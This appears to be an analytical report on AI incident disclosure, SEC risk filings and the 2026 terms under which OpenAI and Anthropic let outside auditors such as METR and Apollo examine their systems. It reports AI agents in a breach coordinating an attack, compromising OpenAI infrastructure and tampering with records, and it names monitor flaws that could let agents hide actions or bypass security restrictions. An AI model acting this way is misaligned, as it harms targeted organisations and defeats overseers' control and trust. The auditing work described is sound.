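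In its 2025 study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the HHS inspector general recommended that the Medicare agency make sure inspectors prioritise hospitals' duty to track harm. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was closed that November without action.

### What companies tell investors about AI

Listed companies in the United States must already describe their material risks, including those from AI, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with incidents recorded in three public databases.

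The study began with 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026. Only 2,230 involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had usable filings from both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. The models agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

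The researchers counted an incident as disclosed if the company had warned of that type of risk, even if it didn't mention the incident. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That incident counts as disclosed because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet gave no matching warning before or afterwards, so that incident counts as missed.

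| Warning before the incident | Warning or report afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

An auditor learns very little from a general warning. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7 per cent). After another 23, they revised a warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved, as Tesla did when it named its Full Self-Driving feature after a fatal crash. In the large group of incidents with warnings both before and after, companies usually left the warning unchanged or changed it without adding anything about the risk.

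Allmendinger and colleagues stress that an undisclosed incident is not evidence that a company broke the law. A misleading image in Google's search results, for example, may harm someone without mattering to an investor in Alphabet. The study therefore can't give a compliance rate, but it shows what companies disclose when the duty to disclose depends on investors' interests.

Companies had warned of the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies include harms in their filings when those harms become a financial risk to the company. This pattern could reflect calculation, but companies that follow the rule exactly would also produce it, since the rule covers only risks that matter to investors.

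Companies subject to the same rule differed widely in how often they had warned of the relevant risk before an incident. Tesla had done so before 93 per cent of its incidents, Amazon before 8 of 150 and Apple before 12 of 72. Materiality explains part of the gap, since driver assistance is central to Tesla's business and a single AI failure may matter less to a company the size of Apple. It also leaves room for each company's lawyers to judge differently what belongs in a filing.

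Disclosure has increased sharply, with the share of missed incidents falling from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, even though the SEC declined to adopt specific rules for AI. This seems to count against the formal view. But European laws on online platforms and AI came into force during the same period, and the study can't separate their effects from those of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Companies began to warn of many types of risk at around the same time, so a shared cause, perhaps investors' growing interest in AI, seems more likely than gradual imitation.

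Companies may issue more warnings without providing more information. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that the warnings then became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach. The cultural view predicts this kind of outward compliance. A cautious lawyer might also favor broad warnings out of calculation, because they offer some protection against investor lawsuits and reveal nothing about a particular failure.

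The method is generous to companies. Almost half of the valid matches that the researchers checked rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and a stricter comparison would have found fewer disclosures. On the other hand, if any warning about AI harm had counted, the share of missed incidents would have fallen to 26 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues list five limits:

- The incident databases depend on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries.
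- The sample leaves out private companies. OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any company that files with the SEC except Alphabet, and Anthropic is also outside the sample.
- A matching type of risk doesn't show that the filing described the incident adequately.
- The language models that did the coding may have misread incidents or filings.
- The study observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so it can't show whether a missed incident was financially unimportant or wrongly left out.

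The first two limits matter most for AI logs. A researcher can't check a filing against an incident that was never reported in the news. The Hugging Face breach would not be in the sample, however much attention it received, because OpenAI doesn't file with the SEC.

### Which duties organisations obey

| Duty | What triggers it | How outsiders can detect a failure | Penalty | What researchers found |
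|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an FOI request | A written request | The requester gets no answer | The requester can appeal to an independent body | 20.6% of parish councils replied |
| Post results of a drug trial | A set time after the trial's main data are complete | The trial is already on a public register | Fines, in practice only after 2016 | Sponsors posted all 41 approval trials studied |
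| Report patient harm outside the hospital | Medical criteria or a state's list | Somebody reviews patients' records | Loss of some Medicare payments, for the federal duty | Hospitals reported 5 of 15 recorded events |
| Describe material risks in SEC filings | What a reasonable investor would consider important | News coverage or a lawsuit | Liability for misleading statements | Companies reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, though the law may not have required more |

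All four duties specify who should receive the information, so that can't explain why compliance varied. A clear trigger for disclosure probably improves compliance. A trial's completion date needs little interpretation, whereas hospital staff must decide when an infection began. The SEC's test leaves companies the most discretion. The frontier AI laws similarly require a developer to judge whether a model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

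Companies can include specific safety records in securities filings when the law names those records. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. But a clear trigger for disclosure is not enough, because the parish councils had one too and most didn't reply.

Independent detection is a better-supported explanation for compliance. Compliance was highest among drug companies whose trials the enforcing agency already knew about, and much lower in hospitals, where regulators rarely compare reports with patients' records. The people who emailed the councils also knew when they had received no answer, but they didn't pursue it. Detection therefore seems to matter most when the person who notices can do something about it. This probably also explains why American agencies answered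 Congress more readily than they answered the public.

The evidence on penalties is less clear. Hospitals failed to report most of the events even though they risked losing money, while drug companies posted results before fines were a practical threat. Neither case shows that penalties don't work, because hospitals that expect nobody to check have little reason to fear them. The SEC has also punished companies for misleading disclosures, including Facebook, which paid $100 million in 2019 over what it told investors about the risk that people would misuse its users' data. That penalty gives companies a reason to word their warnings carefully, but not necessarily to report each incident.

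A randomised experiment found that legal requests get more answers than informal ones, and a second experiment in another country supports this. The other claims rest on comparisons between organisations that differ in size, staff and what they have to lose. None of these studies changed the penalty or the chance of detection while keeping everything else the same. Together they give fairly good grounds for thinking that a legal duty increases disclosure, but weaker grounds for saying which part of the duty causes the increase.

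For AI companies, independent detection would be the hardest feature to provide, because a regulator may have only the company's report of an incident inside its network. To check that report, inspectors would need to read a random sample of the company's logs and look for events its staff had failed to report, much as the inspector general's doctors did with patients' records.

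## How AI companies responded to outside auditors in 2026

No law giving outside auditors a right to read an AI company's logs took effect in 2026. Illinois passed one in July, but its audits don't begin until 2028. During the year, OpenAI and Anthropic went from letting evaluators test models remotely to giving them desks, company devices and internal records. This is a rough test of the formal view, because access should have stayed about the same if legal rules determined what auditors could see.

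In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, the connection developers use to send requests to a model. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning text and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this condition, but readers could not know whether the review had changed anything.

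### Six days at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI invited two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to investigate the Hugging Face breach at its San Francisco offices. They planned to stay two days, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31, but according to METR they worked there for six because OpenAI asked them back twice. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put its datasets together, so they returned on August 5 and 6 to resolve these and run more experiments. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts on August 15 and 16.

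Until the third visit, Cotra's team thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They then learned that it was an agent's name, and that the agent it usually referred to had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. If OpenAI had kept to the original two, the published account might have missed the agent that did most to organise the rest.

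OpenAI set the review's date range, June 26 to July 13. Almost all the transcripts the team reviewed came from July 7 or later, and The New York Times described the scope as a single week. According to METR, the review left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to fix the problems. The team didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims. The June 27 alert fell within the dates, but METR's main questions were about what the agents did, how they worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with records, and didn't cover the staff's decision to let that run continue.

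The investigators could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, though agents had altered some of these. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR quoted raw reasoning text more than 100 times in its private report to OpenAI. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. METR stated at the start of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

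The limit on quotations plausibly protects trade secrets, since long stretches of raw reasoning might show a competitor how OpenAI trains its models. It probably did little harm to readers' understanding, because a paraphrase usually kept the point. The limits on scope did more harm, and a redaction statement can't make up for them because it covers only what the investigators had seen.

METR also admitted that its report was influenced by a pressure not written into any contract. The team knew that the report might make AI developers less willing to invite outsiders after serious incidents, and wrote that such concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". It stood by its claims and conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. Rumman Chowdhury, a former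 US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

In its defence, OpenAI says it invited the researchers in and supported publication of their findings. A spokesperson said the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that OpenAI would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. METR largely agreed, describing OpenAI as very forthcoming and noting that the company had brought in outsiders while its own staff were still working out what had happened.

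Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was less satisfied, even though Redwood had supplied one of the investigators. He told The New York Times that the investigation had covered "a small part" of events, and arguably not the most important parts. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that AI companies could give outsiders access to their systems, since the nuclear and aircraft industries do so despite their own concerns about intellectual property.

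OpenAI had no evident legal duty to let outside investigators in, and it gave them more time and data than it had promised. But it also chose which part of the story they could check, and it excluded the part about its own security. It may have had a good reason, since a company that is still closing holes in its network wouldn't want to describe them. But nothing on the public record suggests that a law required the exclusion.

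### A second review in the same weeks

In a separate pilot for embedded evaluation, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, testing the system that monitors the company's agents. According to Reuters, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

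METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another might have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike the team investigating the breach, these researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

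In the same few weeks, OpenAI gave the same two organisations different rights to tell readers about redactions. No statute explains the difference, but the subject matter explains some of it, since a detailed description of a flaw in a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a future model, exploit it. That is a reason to hide the details of a flaw, but it hardly applies to a statement that OpenAI had removed something. Timing may also matter, because the pilot began on the day OpenAI publicly connected its agents to the breach, so the parties had probably worked out its terms before outsiders took much interest in them.

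### Public pledges and private terms

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators as part of a call to slow AI development. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

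OpenAI added conditions on September 22. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported four areas for testing and seven principles for assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. The company also wanted to agree on scope and access before testing and to protect sensitive information, while leaving assessors in control of their findings. Security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, so a delay isn't suspicious in itself. A delay would matter more for an incident record, because the company can't go back and fix a decision to ignore an alert.

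Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed it. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind the companies already used with some evaluators, which could bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

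By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on, according to one person. Anthropic told Reuters that it was inaccurate to say it sought significant control in "all" of its discussions, which leaves open that it did so in some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If that is accurate, OpenAI had given up an approval right that it still held over METR's post in June.

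These accounts of the negotiations come from unnamed people, and neither company has published its drafts. But in their replies, the companies dispute how much control they sought more than whether they sought any, and the terms Anthropic announced the following week are consistent with these accounts.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". Reuters reported that the six evaluators had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

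Anthropic did not give the embedded evaluators access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it aims to share them, after internal approval, when a question requires them. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

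METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. These include customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

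Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the third tier. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access once the review is finished. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's.

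Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything it knows because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Neither reason is a legal prohibition. The company compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners or write their terms.

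### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's first major publication about Anthropic after this announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out under older terms. It assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let METR interview employees. The company could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

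Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. The redactions matter more than usual because, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

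METR's published conclusions included some that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

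Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the exact causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He added that this work had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them.

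His argument is stronger for techniques than for incidents. Any competitor could use a description of how a company speeds up its research, but an account of why staff ignored an alert is useful mainly to people who want to prevent a repeat or to sue. A company that removed most of the evidence from an incident report would need another justification.

From mid-October, METR had different rights in two projects at Anthropic. In one, the company could remove anything that wasn't public, and in the other it could remove only material in a few agreed categories. The same law applied to both projects, as it had at OpenAI in the summer.

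### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. OpenAI will show them selected models, relevant training data, records of changes it made during training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged.

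METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and OpenAI's software rewards its successes. METR can decide what to look for and will see logs of the model's attempts and the alerts they trigger, but only for this run. This is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed, according to a footnote quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz writes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

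Transluce has about six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI runs on models after training, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer assessment may follow in early 2027. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

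Apollo's terms are the most detailed. They allow OpenAI to withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data simply because it was unfavourable. OpenAI also cannot redact material for that reason alone, though redactions may cover the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain publicly how any redaction affects its conclusions.

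Apollo may talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined.

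These rules would matter a great deal in investigating an incident like the June 27 alert. If responders made a decision in conversation and never wrote it down, an auditor could learn about it only from them. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would choose which responders to make available and whether to confirm what they said. An employee outside the approved group couldn't speak in confidence. Few people are likely to volunteer after the October dismissals of three researchers who had worked with outsiders.

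Critics mostly judged the programme against Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but noted that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate.

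OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access", including to some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. That may well be true of the models, but it differs from an employee's access, since employees can read their colleagues' messages and ask anyone a question.

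| Auditor and company | Access | Main limits | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, breach investigation, OpenAI, July–August | More than a thousand unredacted transcripts, read on site; answers from staff | June 26 to July 13 only; nothing on OpenAI's infrastructure or its own investigation | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; the team could say whether this affected its conclusions |
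| METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot, OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Researchers accompanied on site; system as it stood by July 21 | Broad summary only; the team could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR, research speed, Anthropic, August–October | Internal data, private risk report, staff interviews | Narrow set of questions about the speed of research | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could say so |
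| METR, embedded team, Anthropic, from October | Comparable to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data or privileged material; architecture restricted | No approval needed; redactions in narrow categories, open to public challenge |
| SecureBio, first tier, Anthropic, from October | One chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff only | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
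| Transluce, OpenAI, from November | Selected models, alignment tests and supporting documents | About six weeks | No public results about internal-only models |

### Incidents that no auditor was invited to examine

All these agreements let the company decide which incidents outsiders investigate. In the months after the breach, AI companies admitted to other cases of models misbehaving. Anthropic and Meta reported smaller ones, according to The New York Times, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions one in which a model hacked an Australian government website. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he believed the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented but couldn't know for sure, "because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary".

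California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety and accountability. These are allegations, and the number depends on what the state counts as an incident. Even if it is several times too high, the summer's outside investigation covered only part of one of many incidents. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, the state may obtain records that OpenAI has not shown to any auditor.

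Companies have a reasonable excuse for some delay. METR's team needed three visits and a lot of computing to understand one week of logs, and a developer that reviews months of them will need longer. But this excuses a delay in explaining an incident more than a delay in announcing it. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach long before it understood what the agents had been trying to do. A company that finishes reading its logs before it warns an affected organisation has chosen to delay the warning.

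### Why the terms changed

The formal view explains editorial control poorly. Anthropic's position shifted within about three days in October, and each company gave METR different redaction rights in different projects at the same time. Confidentiality contracts bound the evaluators, but the companies rewrote those contracts.

Legal risk better explains what Anthropic still withholds. Even the METR team with employee-like access can't see Anthropic's customer data or privileged legal material. Sharing these could break a promise to somebody else or weaken the company's position in court. But a company could do more than Anthropic has done, such as removing names from customer data, so the law doesn't fully explain even these exclusions. Anthropic restricts access to model architecture for a different reason, fear of leaks, and is willing to make exceptions.

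Calculation fits the redactions better than the other views. OpenAI limited quotations from raw reasoning, and Anthropic removed evidence about what was speeding up its research, but both left in unwelcome conclusions. This suggests they were more concerned about competitors than about embarrassment. However, the limits on the audits' scope could have spared a company embarrassment without any redactions. OpenAI promised Apollo that it would not withhold data for being unfavourable, but the promise covers only the agreed questions, none of which concerns how staff responded to an incident.

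Mikita Balesni's account gives the cultural view some support. The week he left OpenAI, Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had promised much more. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and "nobody had a good answer", according to his statement in Mowshowitz's post. People following a deliberate policy should have been able to explain it. However, Balesni may have asked people who hadn't made the decision, and he has a dispute with the company. Anthropic gives known evaluators more freedom than new ones, which also looks like trust that grows with familiarity, though a cautious manager weighing the risks would do the same.

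Publicity probably mattered too. Reuters published its story about the private demands in the week of October 12, after Anthropic's talks had shifted, so the article can't have caused that change, though reporters' questions might have if they came early enough. The chief executives' pledges seem a likelier cause, because after September 12 anyone could compare a restrictive contract with what they had promised. OpenAI's three dismissed researchers published their letter on October 8, which may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but the company that had changed its position by then was Anthropic.

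Political pressure was also growing. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pledge that leading AI companies signed in September. OpenAI didn't say that politics forced it to start the programme, though ITPro treats the statement as an admission that it did. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, so it may explain why OpenAI invited assessors but not why it set the terms it did.

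Both companies made similar pledges in a similar political climate, yet Anthropic gave METR broader access than OpenAI gave anyone. Their circumstances may explain the difference. Anthropic had proposed the scheme, had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year, and was about to offer shares to the public. OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of a breach, copyright suits from publishers and then a suit from California, so each new document about its failures carried more legal risk. On that reading, the formal and calculated views both apply, because litigation makes disclosure riskier without forbidding it. With only two companies to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from lawsuits and how much from habit or strategy.

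Outside auditors got their widest access to the logs of a serious incident in July and August, before either chief executive had made any pledge. By then OpenAI could no longer keep the incident secret. None of its November agreements gives an auditor the right to investigate future incidents.
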